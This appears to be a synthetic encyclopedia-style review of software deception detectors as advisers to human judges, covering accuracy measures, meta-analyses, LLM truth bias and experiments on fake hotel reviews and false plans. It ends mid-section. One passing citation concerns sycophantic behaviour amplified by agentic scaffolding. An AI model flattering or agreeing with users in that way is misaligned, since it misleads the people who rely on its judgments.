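# Algorithmic deception detectors as aids to human judges

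## Deception detectors, human judges and how their accuracy is measured

A deception detector is software that outputs a verdict or a score on whether a statement, a review, a video or an AI model's answer is deceptive. Researchers have worked on such software for some 25 years, mostly on text, because people are poor at telling lies from truths unaided. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) notes that people strongly disapprove of delegating the decision to a machine in law and other fields where a wrong verdict can ruin somebody. The usual proposal is therefore for the machine to advise and a person to decide. Here, the judge is whoever makes the final decision, in a courtroom or anywhere else, and the advice is whatever the judge sees of the detector's output.

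A moderator at a travel website may have to decide whether to keep a hotel review that software has labelled "deceptive". She may know that the software is right about three times in four, but not whether it is right this time. She could treat an honest guest as a fraud by accepting a wrong label, or leave a fake review online by rejecting a correct one. Whether the label helps her depends on how accurate it is compared with her own judgment, and on whether she can spot the cases in which it is wrong.

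### From labelled examples to a verdict

Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports describing 6,136 text detectors, most of which were developed in the same way. Researchers collect statements that they know, or assume, to be true or false. They turn each text into numbers, fit a statistical model to the numbers, and use the model to label new statements as true or false.

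There are several ways to turn a text into numbers. Older detectors rely on dictionary programs such as Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, which count how many words in a text fall into categories such as pronouns or emotion words. Others count every word or short word sequence. Newer ones use embeddings, long lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A simple model such as logistic regression then combines the numbers into a suspicion score:

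score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

Here each x is a feature of the text, such as the share of words that are pronouns, each w is the weight of that feature, and b is a constant. Training chooses the weights so that known lies score close to 1 and known truths close to 0. The detector labels a text "deceptive" if its score is above a threshold, often 0.5. Whoever runs the detector can raise or lower the threshold.

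Fine-tuning makes hand-picked features unnecessary. Researchers take a language model such as BERT, already trained on a large body of general text, and train it further on statements labelled as lies or truths. They can also skip this further training and prompt a large language model to judge whether a statement is a lie.

The weak point of these detectors is the labels on their training examples. Researchers usually collect lies by asking people to lie. In the most widely reused set of hotel reviews, paid crowd workers wrote the fake reviews and the genuine ones came from TripAdvisor, so a detector may partly learn to tell the two groups of writers apart. Other researchers ask each participant for one true and one false statement, which removes that difference but still relies on participants following the instructions. Loconte and colleagues point to evidence that people include invented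 details in their true accounts and base their false ones on real memories.

Only 12.46% of the reports in their review used labels that could be fully checked, for instance when participants described an object or a video that the researchers also had. Another 38.06% relied on whether participants had been instructed to lie or tell the truth, and 25.95% inferred the labels from something else, such as a court's decision or human raters' impressions. Inferred labels pass human errors on to the detector. Accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher with instruction-based labels than with checkable ones. The reviewers suggest this may be because assigning people to lie or tell the truth separates lies from truths more cleanly. If so, some of the detectors' reported success is due to the design of the experiments.

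### Measures of accuracy

Suppose that a judge without any advice reads 100 reviews, of which 50 are deceptive. These are invented results:

| | Judge answers "deceptive" | Judge answers "truthful" | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deceptive reviews | 24 | 26 | 50 |
| Truthful reviews | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of items that are deceptive, here 50%. Accuracy is the share of all judgments that are correct (24 plus 30 out of 100, or 54%). The hit rate is the share of lies that the judge calls lies (24 of 50, or 48%), and the false-positive rate is the share of truths that the judge calls lies (20 of 50, or 40%). The accusation rate is the share of all items that the judge calls deceptive, rightly or wrongly (44%). This judge calls 56 reviews truthful although only 50 are, which shows truth bias, the tendency to judge more items truthful than the base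 rate warrants.

An accuracy figure means little without the base rate. A judge who never calls a review fake scores 50% on this set of 50 fake and 50 genuine reviews, but would score 90% on a set with one fake in ten. Accuracy also depends on the threshold. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags 37 of the fakes and 13 of the genuine reviews, for an accuracy of 74%. If its operator lowers the threshold to 0.3, the same scores might lead it to flag 44 fakes and 24 genuine reviews. The hit rate would rise from 74% to 88%, the false-positive rate from 26% to 48%, and the number of flagged reviews from 50 to 68, while accuracy would fall to 70%.

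Researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve") to describe the scores independently of any threshold. Pairing each of the 50 fakes with each of the 50 genuine reviews gives 2,500 pairs, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the fake has the higher suspicion score, with ties counting half. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Loconte and colleagues (2025) report that one simple detector of fake hotel reviews, which used only the proportion of distinct names, places and similar items in the text, reached an AUC of 0.67 on positive reviews and 0.65 on negative ones. For a judge who answers only yes or no, the AUC is the average of the hit rate and the share of truths accepted, which in the table is (0.48 + 0.60) / 2, or 0.54.

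The measures separate discrimination from the threshold. Discrimination is the ability to tell lies from truths, and the threshold is how much suspicion it takes before a person or a program calls something a lie. Lowering the threshold can produce many more accusations without improving discrimination.

### People without help

The invented judge is close to the real average. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged messages from strangers without training or technical aid. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages, most often audiovisual recordings, and the typical message lasted 52 seconds. On average, people were right 54% of the time, recognising 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. The best group averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but small samples account for much of that spread.

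Bond and DePaulo do not regard this result as a total failure, since it is reliably above chance and, measured in standard deviations, larger than most effects that social psychologists study. Still, a moderator with a queue of reviews would get only four more verdicts right in a hundred than by tossing a coin. Professional experience does not appear to help much. Bond and DePaulo's data include 2,842 people whose work should have made them expert, and Loconte and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as evidence that expertise brings no significant improvement.

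In studies where people caught more of the lies, they also misjudged more of the truths; the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53. The share of messages that people believed was almost unrelated to their overall accuracy (a correlation of −0.008). Bond and DePaulo conclude that the groups differed mainly in how readily they judged a message to be a lie, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths. If so, urging people to be more suspicious would mostly replace missed lies with misjudged truths.

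Communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory offers an explanation for the bias towards belief. Most of what people hear is honest, so they believe by default and become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an inconsistency or a warning from a third party. This habit leads to few errors in daily life but more in experiments, where typically half of all messages are lies.

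In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested two possible explanations for people's low discrimination between lies and truths. People may rely on the wrong signs, or lies may give off few valid signs. A software detector can correct for the first problem by giving each sign its proper weight, but it cannot weigh signs that are absent from the text.

### How accurate text detectors are

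Detectors do clearly better than people's 54%, which suggests that texts contain some evidence that people overlook. Reported accuracy ranges from about 60% to 90%, according to Loconte and colleagues. Their 2026 meta-analysis of 3,653 models on 97 datasets found an accuracy of 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) for an even mix of lies and truths. When nine in ten items were in one class, the average detector was 83.6% accurate, which is worse than the 90% achieved by always choosing the larger class.

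Comparing pooled accuracy figures for machines and people is risky because the two groups mostly judged different material. Loconte and colleagues report a study that supports the comparison and tested both on the same kind of material, transcripts of interviews with unexpected questions. Lay judges reached 54.7% accuracy and expert judges 59.4%. Machine-learning models reached 69.4% with features taken from psychological theory and 77.3% with features chosen from the data.

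Better language technology has improved accuracy surprisingly little. In the meta-analysis, embeddings improved on simple counts of linguistic features by 1.5 percentage points, and fine-tuned language models improved on older statistical classifiers by 3.5 points. Trained people who code statements by hand, using a fixed list of criteria, are about 70% accurate. Loconte and colleagues infer a ceiling of 70% to 75% under the field's current research practices. This inference is reasonable for the work they cover, but they searched the literature in March 2025, so it doesn't account for the newest models.

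The more pressing problem for a judge is that a detector's advertised accuracy may not hold for her material. Researchers tested only 23.96% of the models on a dataset other than the one used for training. In those tests, accuracy fell by up to 4.7 points on average, but some individual failures were far worse. In earlier studies that the meta-analysis cites, detectors that could recognise false opinions dropped to chance on false statements of intention, and some verbal signs that carried over between topics in one language did not carry over to another language. A detector trained on hotel reviews may therefore not work on insurance claims, and the judge usually cannot tell from the label alone.

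### Large language models as detectors

Prompting a large language model is the easiest way to get a verdict, and it needs no labelled lies. The evidence on how well it works is mixed, and much of it concerns bias. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and early models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The people were right 50% to 53% of the time and believed 59% to 64% of the statements, while the models labelled 67% to 99% of them true. A detector at the top of that range is almost no help to a moderator because it labels nearly every statement true.

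Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, are somewhat less likely than other models to label a statement true. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) had eight models make 4,800 judgments. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the reasoning models labelled 59.3% of the statements true on average and the others 71.0%, though the gap was not consistent from model to model.

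The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, judged whether people in recordings were lying. The model was most accurate, at 57.7%, when speakers described their feelings about friends, and it labelled 71.7% of those statements true, according to the study's abstract. It leaned towards "lie" on interrogations about cheating. Instructing it to answer as an FBI agent or as an undergraduate made no meaningful difference.

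*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a university account of the research, reports that in one of the 12 studies the model correctly classified 85.8% of the lies and 19.5% of the truths. Its false-positive rate was therefore 80.5%, so its accuracy on lies is misleading when reported alone. If half the statements were lies, the model would be right about 53% of the time and would label about 83% of all speakers as liars.

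Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tried to improve language models' verdicts by giving the models expert knowledge. They took 700 statements from five published datasets, which included hotel reviews, court transcripts and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Four models judged each statement under the core principles of each of seven theories of deception. For half of the 39,200 judgments, a search program also retrieved six relevant passages from the theory's literature and added them to the prompt.

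The passages did not improve accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without. The choice of theory moved accuracy only between 50.9% and 58.8%, but it changed the threshold for calling a statement true much more. The models labelled 88.1% of the statements true under truth-default theory and only 32.2% under the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details that somebody could check. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for judging statements when the evidence was thin, but no additional evidence. Bond and DePaulo found a similar pattern across groups of people.

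These results fit poorly with the 2026 meta-analysis, in which large language models trailed older classifiers by just 1.2 points. That estimate comes from 12 reports and adjusts for differences between datasets and methods, so it cannot be compared directly with 54.6%. Prompting probably explains some of the gap. Markowitz and Levine gave the models no labelled examples, and they cite earlier work in which examples improved accuracy. That work also found accuracy of nearly 80% on court transcripts but only slightly above chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. The age of the models matters too. Two of the four in the 2026 study, GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024, and the most accurate was the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also the most inclined to answer "truthful". For now, a language model's verdict on a statement deserves trust only after someone has measured the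 model's hit rate and false-positive rate on that kind of statement.

### How advice reaches the judge

Even a well-tested detector helps only if the judge uses it well. Appropriate reliance means following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. A moderator judging a review cannot tell at the time whether she is making either error, because she does not know whether the review is deceptive.

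Most joint systems are meant to achieve complementarity, in which judge and machine together are more accurate than either alone. This is a demanding standard, because a detector can improve a judge's accuracy without meeting it. Suppose the moderator alone is right 54% of the time and the detector alone 74%. If the detector's advice raises her accuracy to 65%, she gains eleven percentage points, but the website would still do nine points better by applying the detector's labels automatically. Whether 65% counts as a success depends on whether automatic decisions are acceptable.

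Experimenters have varied how the detector's advice reaches the judge. Some show the detector's verdict on every item. Others let judges choose whether to see it, so only those who want the advice receive it. Judges may be free to overrule the detector completely, or may only be able to adjust its score within fixed limits, as Loconte and colleagues describe.

Researchers also choose when to show participants the algorithm's flags. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, used clips from a television game show in which contestants promise to share a prize and then secretly decide whether to keep their word. Some participants saw the flag before a clip, and others saw it afterwards, when they had had a chance to form their own impression. Only four of the 20 clips carried a flag, two for contestants whom the algorithm rated very likely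 to take the whole prize and two for contestants whom it rated very likely to share.

Detectors also differ in how much information they give the judge. A label alone doesn't show whether the score was 0.51 or 0.99. In a 2025 experiment, Loconte and colleagues showed participants a fictitious detector's verdict and its confidence in that verdict, and told them that its overall accuracy was either 54% or 89%. Other designers add an explanation, such as by highlighting the words that raised the score. A moderator who sees those words can at least check whether they have anything to do with lying.

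## Experiments on fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones with different levels of help from a detector. The help increased in steps, from a few highlighted words to the detector's verdict with a statement of its accuracy. To score the answers, they needed reviews already labeled as fake or genuine.

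### The Chicago reviews

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) built such a collection in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. Known fakes are hard to find online because a good fake looks genuine, so they commissioned some. They paid 400 people in the United States one dollar each to write a fake review through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The writers had to imagine that they worked in a hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a realistic, positive review that appeared to come from a guest. The writers produced 20 reviews for each of the 20 most popular Chicago hotels on TripAdvisor and took about eight minutes per review.

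For the genuine half, the researchers started with all 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. They kept only five-star reviews in English with at least 150 characters and dropped those by first-time reviewers, whom they considered more likely to be fraudsters. From the remaining 2,124, they chose 400 about as long as the fakes. This procedure makes it likely that the reviewers had stayed at the hotels but does not verify it. The collection later grew by 400 fake and 400 genuine negative reviews, according to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021).

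Three students volunteered to judge 160 of the positive reviews, half of them fake. They were right 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% of the time, and only the best of them did clearly better than guessing. All three showed truth bias. One called fewer than 12% of the reviews deceptive, catching 18.8% of the fakes and misjudging 5% of the genuine reviews. Ott and colleagues also calculated the result of calling a review deceptive whenever at least one student did. This rule would have caught 61.3% of the fakes but misjudged 40% of the genuine reviews. Its accuracy of 60.6% was no better than the best student's.

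Simple detectors did much better. One that used the frequencies of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech reached 73.0% accuracy, and one that used the categories of Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count reached 76.8%. Adding counts of single words and word pairs to those categories raised accuracy to 89.8%. The researchers tested each detector only on reviews of hotels that were not in its training data.

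The words "Chicago", "my", "luxury", "vacation" and "husband" were among the strongest signs of a fake review, while "floor", "bathroom", "small" and "location" pointed to a genuine one. Ott and colleagues suggest that people who have never seen a hotel find it hard to invent its layout, so they write about the reason for the trip. The fake reviews also used "I" and "my" often, which was more surprising because liars in earlier studies had tended to avoid referring to themselves. The fake reviewers may have wanted to stress their claim to have been there.

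The collection suits research on advice because people's accuracy on it is close to 50% and detectors' is close to 90%, so advice has a lot of room to help. Judging a hotel review also takes no professional training, so experimenters can recruit hundreds of judges online. Later work continued to use the task. For example, *To Err Is AI!* (2024) combined it with labels and highlighted words from a fine-tuned BERT model to test whether a debugging exercise leads people to rely on a detector more appropriately.

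### From highlighted words to labels

Lai and Tan trained a linear support vector machine on 80% of the 1,600 reviews and tested it on the other 320. Like logistic regression, it adds up weighted features, here the words of a review, but it is trained to find the weights that separate the fake reviews from the genuine ones by the widest margin. It classified 87% of the test reviews correctly.

The judges were Mechanical Turk workers. Each practised on three reviews, saw the correct answers, and then judged 20 test reviews with one form of help or none. Each condition had 80 judges and so produced 1,600 judgments. The judges earned five cents per review and two cents more for each correct answer, and they could ignore the detector.

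Three groups saw explanations but no label. The first saw the ten words with the largest weights highlighted in a single colour. The second saw them in shades of blue, with darker shades for larger weights. Neither version showed whether a word pointed to a fake or a genuine review, because that might have revealed the detector's prediction. The third group saw two similar reviews from the training data, one fake and one genuine.

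Five other groups saw the detector's label. One saw only the label, and another was also told, truthfully, that the detector was about 87% accurate. The other three saw the label with the two similar reviews, with the shaded words, or with shading on randomly chosen words. The table gives Lai and Tan's results for all nine conditions and for the detector alone.

| Help shown to participants | Accuracy | Correct labels followed | Wrong labels followed |
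|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
| Two similar reviews | 54.4% | – | – |
| Ten highlighted words | 55.9% | – | – |
| Ten words shaded by weight | 57.6% | – | – |
| Label | 61.9% | 65.1% | 60.0% |
| Label and randomly shaded words | 69.3% | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% | 75.5% | 69.8% |
| Label and ten words shaded by weight | 72.5% | 79.4% | 74.1% |
| Label and statement of 87% accuracy | 74.6% | 81.1% | 69.8% |
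| Detector alone | 87.0% | – | – |

Explanations without a label added between 3.3 and 6.5 percentage points, though the smallest gain, from the similar reviews, could be due to chance. Part of the gain from highlighting may have come from the practice reviews. One participant noticed many highlighted cases of "my" in a fake practice review and then looked for the same pattern. Someone who had not seen that example might not have known how to interpret a highlighted "my".

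A label alone raised participants' accuracy by 10.8 percentage points over no help, and a label with the accuracy statement raised it by 23.5. The best group was still 12.4 points below the detector's accuracy of 87%, which participants could have matched by copying every label. Those who saw only the label rejected about a third of the correct labels. They had no information about the detector's accuracy, so some under-reliance is understandable.

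### Following correct and wrong labels

Lai and Tan use "trust" for the share of labels that participants followed. Splitting it by whether the label was correct shows where the improvement came from. A participant ends up with the right answer by following a correct label or by rejecting a wrong one. The detector was right on 87% of the reviews, so

accuracy = 0.87 × (share of correct labels followed) + 0.13 × (share of wrong labels rejected).

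For the label alone, this gives 0.87 × 0.651 + 0.13 × 0.400, or about 62%. For the label with the accuracy statement, it gives 0.87 × 0.811 + 0.13 × 0.302, or about 74%. The statement raised people's accuracy by almost 14 points because they accepted more correct labels, and lowered it by just over one point because they also accepted more wrong ones.

In all five groups, people followed correct labels more often than wrong ones, which suggests a modest ability to spot the detector's errors. The gap was 5.1 points for the label alone and 11.3 points with the accuracy statement, and it was statistically significant only with that statement and with the random shading. There is no obvious reason why shading random words would help people spot errors when shading the important ones would not, so chance probably plays a part in these differences.

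The shaded words mainly made people more willing to follow the detector. When people saw them along with the label, they followed correct labels 14.3 percentage points more often than with the label alone, and wrong labels 14.1 points more often. This raised their accuracy noticeably only because the detector was usually right. If it had been right half the time and people had followed it at the same rates, their accuracy would have been 52.6% with the label alone and 52.7% with the shaded words added.

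Participants followed 64.4% of the labels when they saw nothing else, 73.4% when the interface also shaded random words, and 78.7% when it shaded the important ones instead. More than half of the increase therefore occurred with random shading, which explained nothing. An explanation may make a detector look more competent whether or not it contains useful information.

Stating an accuracy figure had a similar effect, even when the figure was false. Lai and Tan falsely told additional groups that the same detector was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. These groups followed 78.6%, 76.9% and 74.5% of its labels, not much less than the 79.6% in the group that saw the true figure. People who were told the detector was right half the time followed it ten percentage points more often than people who were told nothing about its accuracy. They were also more accurate, at 70.1% against 61.9%, but only because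 the statement was false and the labels were good.

Participants followed fewer labels when the statement added that 50% accuracy "means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times". They followed 66.8% of them, close to the level without any statement. Many people apparently do not draw the right conclusion from a percentage until someone explains it. The new wording had less effect at a claimed accuracy of 60%, where the share of labels followed fell from 76.9% to 74.3%.

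### Accuracy and the judge's independence

Lai and Tan place the forms of help on a spectrum from full human agency, where people decide on their own, to full automation. They found that accuracy rose as the detector's influence grew. They see this as a trade-off, because they do not want software to decide alone. In their view, a government should not be able to block information automatically, and courts have limited the use of risk scores in sentencing. It was difficult to improve people's accuracy without showing them the detector's labels. But labels may leave people with little say in the decision, especially when shown with a claim of high accuracy.

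Lai and Tan suggest that explanations can soften the trade-off between accuracy and people's freedom to decide for themselves. People who saw the detector's label with shaded words were nearly as accurate as people who saw the label with a statement that the detector was 87% accurate. Lai and Tan think the shaded words put less pressure on people to follow the detector.

The rates at which people followed the labels make this doubtful. Participants relied on the detector about equally in both conditions, following it 78.7% of the time with the shaded words and 79.6% with the accuracy statement. The shaded words also led them to accept more of the wrong labels. If the aim is for people to judge independently, a true statement of accuracy seems preferable, since it at least gives them information they can use. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which reanalyses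 the five conditions with labels, also finds that accuracy information helped people tell when the detector was the better judge.

The statement may, however, have led some participants to read the reviews less carefully because they expected the detector to be right. Participants who saw it finished soonest, in 8.3 minutes on average, while those who compared each review with two similar ones took 14.4 minutes. The extra reviews alone would account for much of the longer time, and Lai and Tan did not measure how closely people read.

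### Tutorials on the detector's patterns

A judge who learned the detector's patterns in advance might not need its verdict. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested this idea with short tutorials. People who only imagine a stay are more likely to name the city than specific places in it, a pattern that gives the paper its title and is hard to understand without an explanation.

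One tutorial was a page of six guidelines from earlier research. According to these, for example, fake reviews contain more superlatives and say more about things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, while genuine reviews are more specific about rooms and locations. Other tutorials used ten training reviews. Participants first guessed whether a review was fake, then saw the correct answer, the detector's label and the ten words most important to the detector. Red words pointed to a fake review and green words to a genuine one.

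Lai and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the ten reviews. One was to pick them at random. Another was an existing algorithm, SP-LIME, which looks for reviews that together cover as many of the detector's important words as possible. It rates the overall importance of word j as

Iⱼ = √(W₁ⱼ + W₂ⱼ + … + Wₙⱼ),

where Wᵢⱼ is the word's importance in review i, or zero if it is not among the ten highlighted words there. The algorithm then searches for the ten reviews whose highlighted words have the highest total importance, counting each word once. The researchers also designed a version based on spaced repetition, the finding that people remember material better when they meet it again after a gap. It counted a word only if the word came up in two reviews at least three places apart in the sequence.

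In the first experiment, 480 people judged 20 reviews each without live help. Lai's doctoral thesis, *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (2022), reports accuracy of 54.6% without a tutorial, 60.4% after the guidelines and 60.9% after ten random reviews. Accuracy was 57.8% with the SP-LIME selection, 57.9% with spaced repetition, and 59.2% with spaced repetition and the guidelines. Only the guidelines alone and the random reviews were reliably better than no tutorial, so the more elaborate ways of choosing examples brought no measurable benefit.

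Participants were poor judges of what had helped them. Of those who took the combination of guidelines and spaced repetition, 90.0% found it useful, but only 61.3% said the same of the random reviews, even though these had led to the highest accuracy.

Interviews with 16 engineering graduate students suggest why the gains were small. All eight students who received guidelines remembered and applied a couple of them, but those who had only the guidelines said there were too many to memorise. All 12 who studied examples could see which words the detector used, but were confused about why those words counted as signs of deception. Many memorised words such as "Chicago", and some made up reasons to help them remember.

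In the second experiment, another 480 people all took the combined tutorial and then received different amounts of live help. Lai reports these results:

| Live help after the tutorial | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None | 60.4% |
| Ten words in shades of blue | 57.8% |
| Ten words in red or green | 70.7% |
| Red and green words, label | 72.3% |
| Red and green words, label, guidelines | 70.5% |
| Red and green words, label, guidelines, statement of 86% accuracy | 74.0% |

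People without live help were 10 to 14 points less accurate than those who saw red and green words, so they had not learned enough from the tutorial to do without the detector. The tutorial did not raise the highest accuracy either, since the best group was about as accurate as the best group in 2019, which had practised on only three reviews. The two experiments recruited participants separately, so small differences between their results mean little.

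Lai and colleagues say the main benefit of the tutorial is that people then did almost as well with coloured words alone as with a label. They take this as a sign that training can preserve human agency. Alternatively, the colours may have revealed the detector's label. That label depends on the sum of the word weights, and the interface coloured the ten words with the largest weights, using darker shades for larger weights. A participant who went with the dominant colour would therefore often arrive at the detector's label without seeing it.

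Even so, the tutorial seems to have helped people use the colours. In a third experiment with 480 participants, those who saw red and green words were right 64.1% of the time without a tutorial and 72.8% after one. The experiment also compared explanations from the support vector machine with those from BERT, the more accurate detector (90.9% against 86.3% on the test reviews).

BERT's advantage did not carry over to the people it was meant to help. Lai and colleagues used LIME, a method that approximates a complex model's behaviour on one text with a simple linear model, to estimate which verdict each word favours and how strongly. With words chosen by applying LIME to BERT, participants were 59.2% accurate without a tutorial and 64.9% accurate with one. With words chosen by BERT's attention values, which indicate how much the model draws on a word but not which verdict the word favours,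 accuracy was 54.1% and 58.2%. The most accurate detector may thus be the wrong choice for judges who see explanations rather than labels.

In the first experiment, 2 of 480 participants beat the detector on the 20 reviews they judged. In the second, 26 of the 320 who saw red and green words did so. This gives Lai and colleagues hope that people and detectors together can outperform detectors alone. The evidence is weak, because a detector with 86% accuracy will get only 15 or 16 out of 20 right on some sets, and among hundreds of participants some will do better than that by luck. The average participant was still more than 12 percentage points less accurate than the detector.

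### Measures of appropriate reliance

In the 2019 experiment, participants saw the label before they answered. Someone who agreed with a correct label may have followed it or already known the answer. To separate these cases, an experimenter can ask for one answer before giving advice and another after. In 2023 work cited in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of appropriate reliance for such experiments. One is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the advice is right, and the other is the share of right first answers that they keep when the advice is wrong.

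Suppose that a moderator judges ten reviews in this way. These results are invented:

| First answer | Advice | Reviews | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong | Right | 4 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 7 |

The moderator received correct advice on four of her wrong answers and corrected three, so she scores 75% on the first measure. She received wrong advice on two of her right answers and kept one, so she scores 50% on the second. Her accuracy rose from 50% (five of ten first answers) to 70%. The detector was also right on seven of the ten, so she would have done equally well by copying it.

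Suppose an explanation persuades her to accept the detector's verdict every time. She corrects the four answers that only the detector had right and gives up the two that only she had right, for scores of 100% and 0%. Her accuracy is still 70%, so by that measure the explanation made no difference, even though she has stopped using her own judgment. With perfect scores on both measures, she would have been right on nine reviews, two more than the detector. She would still have missed the tenth, because she and the detector both got it wrong.

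Reaching those nine would be hard because the moderator knows only that the detector disagreed with her on six reviews, and she has to work out which four it got right. If the explanation merely makes the detector more persuasive, she will correct more of her own errors but also accept more of the detector's.

Research outside the hotel experiments has found much the same pattern. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on answers from large language models, whether the answers were correct or incorrect. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or when the explanations contained inconsistencies. This suggests that an explanation is more useful when it gives people something to check.

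*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more recent experiment in which explanations had a small benefit. They raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points when the advice combined several kinds of input into one verdict and by 3.8 points when it presented them separately. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and in 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. According to the paper, the results should not be taken to mean that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

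Warnings have not solved the problem so far. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people solved reasoning and estimation problems with help from a language model. The researchers added a disclaimer, highlighted the words the model was uncertain about, or had the model imply its answer instead of stating it. Each change reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but the changes generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. A judge who becomes a little more distrustful of all advice will also reject more good advice.

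### Limits of the hotel experiments

Ott and colleagues paid people a dollar each to write one fake review. These writers had no reputation to protect and no filter to get past. A business that buys reviews regularly can study which ones get past filters and adapt. It can also have a language model write them, which the experiments of 2019 and 2020 did not test because all their fakes came from paid human writers. Lai and Tan mention an even simpler trick, copying a genuine review word for word. A detector that uses only the text could not distinguish the copy from the original.

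The experiments may also underestimate what people can contribute. Lai and colleagues split the reviews into training and test sets at random, so the detector was tested on the same kind of reviews it was trained on. In a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" might be part of an honest comparison between the two cities. A person could notice this, but a detector trained on reviews of Chicago hotels would still treat the word as a sign of deception. Participants couldn't make such corrections because all the hotels in the experiments were in Chicago.

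Half of the reviews were fake by design. The share of fakes on real review sites was unclear in 2012, when *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* noted a lack of scholarly studies on it. The paper also raises the argument that review sites are valuable only if deception is rare. Suppose that one review in ten is fake, and that a moderator with a detector's help correctly classifies 75% of both the fake and the genuine reviews. Out of 1,000 reviews, she would catch 75 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 225 of the 900 genuine reviews. Her accuracy would be 75%, the same as in a balanced set, but three out of four reviews she flagged would be genuine.

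Lai and Tan evaluated each form of help by accuracy and by how often people followed the labels, which do not show whether the advice made participants accuse more or fewer reviewers. Participants lost the same two-cent bonus whether they missed a fake or called an honest review deceptive, so they had no financial reason to avoid one error more than the other. Nobody deleted a review or closed an account because of participants' answers. People who know that a false accusation will hurt someone may demand more evidence before they follow a "deceptive" label.

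## Experiments in which judges could overrule a classifier of written statements

Participants in the hotel experiments had little to judge by except the text, but people who judge a statement about somebody's life can also use what they know about weddings, journeys or car accidents. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, give the example of a traveller who plans to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport. A person may notice at once that the Underground does not go there, but a program that counts words will probably miss it.

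In *How humans impair automated deception detection performance* (2021), Kleinberg and Verschuere tested whether judges could use such knowledge to correct a detector's errors. They knew of only two earlier attempts to combine a deception detector with human judges. In one of these, the best detector alone classified hotel reviews with 94.9% accuracy, which left people few errors to correct, and people who saw a detector's labels reached 95.1%.

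### A detector of false plans

Kleinberg and Verschuere recruited 2,027 people online and asked about their most significant activity outside work in the next seven days. Truthful participants described their own plan, such as a brother's wedding. Each liar received another participant's plan that did not match their own and pretended it was theirs. Everyone described the activity as specifically as possible and then gave information that might reassure a reader that they were telling the truth. The researchers removed 387 people, most of them because their answers were too short, and kept 1,640 statements. Because the liars described real plans, a detector could not succeed just by learning which activities people tend to invent.

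The detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree sorts texts by a series of questions about their features, in this case the 93 categories of Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count. After training on 80% of the statements, the detector classified 69% of the rest correctly. A version that used the frequencies of parts of speech reached 64%.

The researchers then recruited 586 judges. Each read five of the test statements, or rather the answers to the first question, which averaged 53 words. The judges gave their verdict on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive), and the researchers assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

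- Judges without advice found the slider at 50 and could move it anywhere.
- Judges who could overrule the detector found the slider at its score and could move it anywhere.
- Judges who could only adjust the score also found the slider there, but could move it by at most ten points in either direction.

The instructions described the score as the judgment of an artificial intelligence program and gave no accuracy figure. Judges earned £1.25, plus 25 pence for each correct answer. Each statement received about three ratings per condition. The researchers averaged these ratings before scoring them, so the results describe small panels more than single judges.

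| | Accuracy | AUC | Accuracy on lies | Accuracy on truths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detector alone | 69% | 0.75 | 76% | 60% |
| Judges without advice | 50% | 0.52 | 24% | 78% |
| Judges who could overrule | 51% | 0.49 | 25% | 76% |
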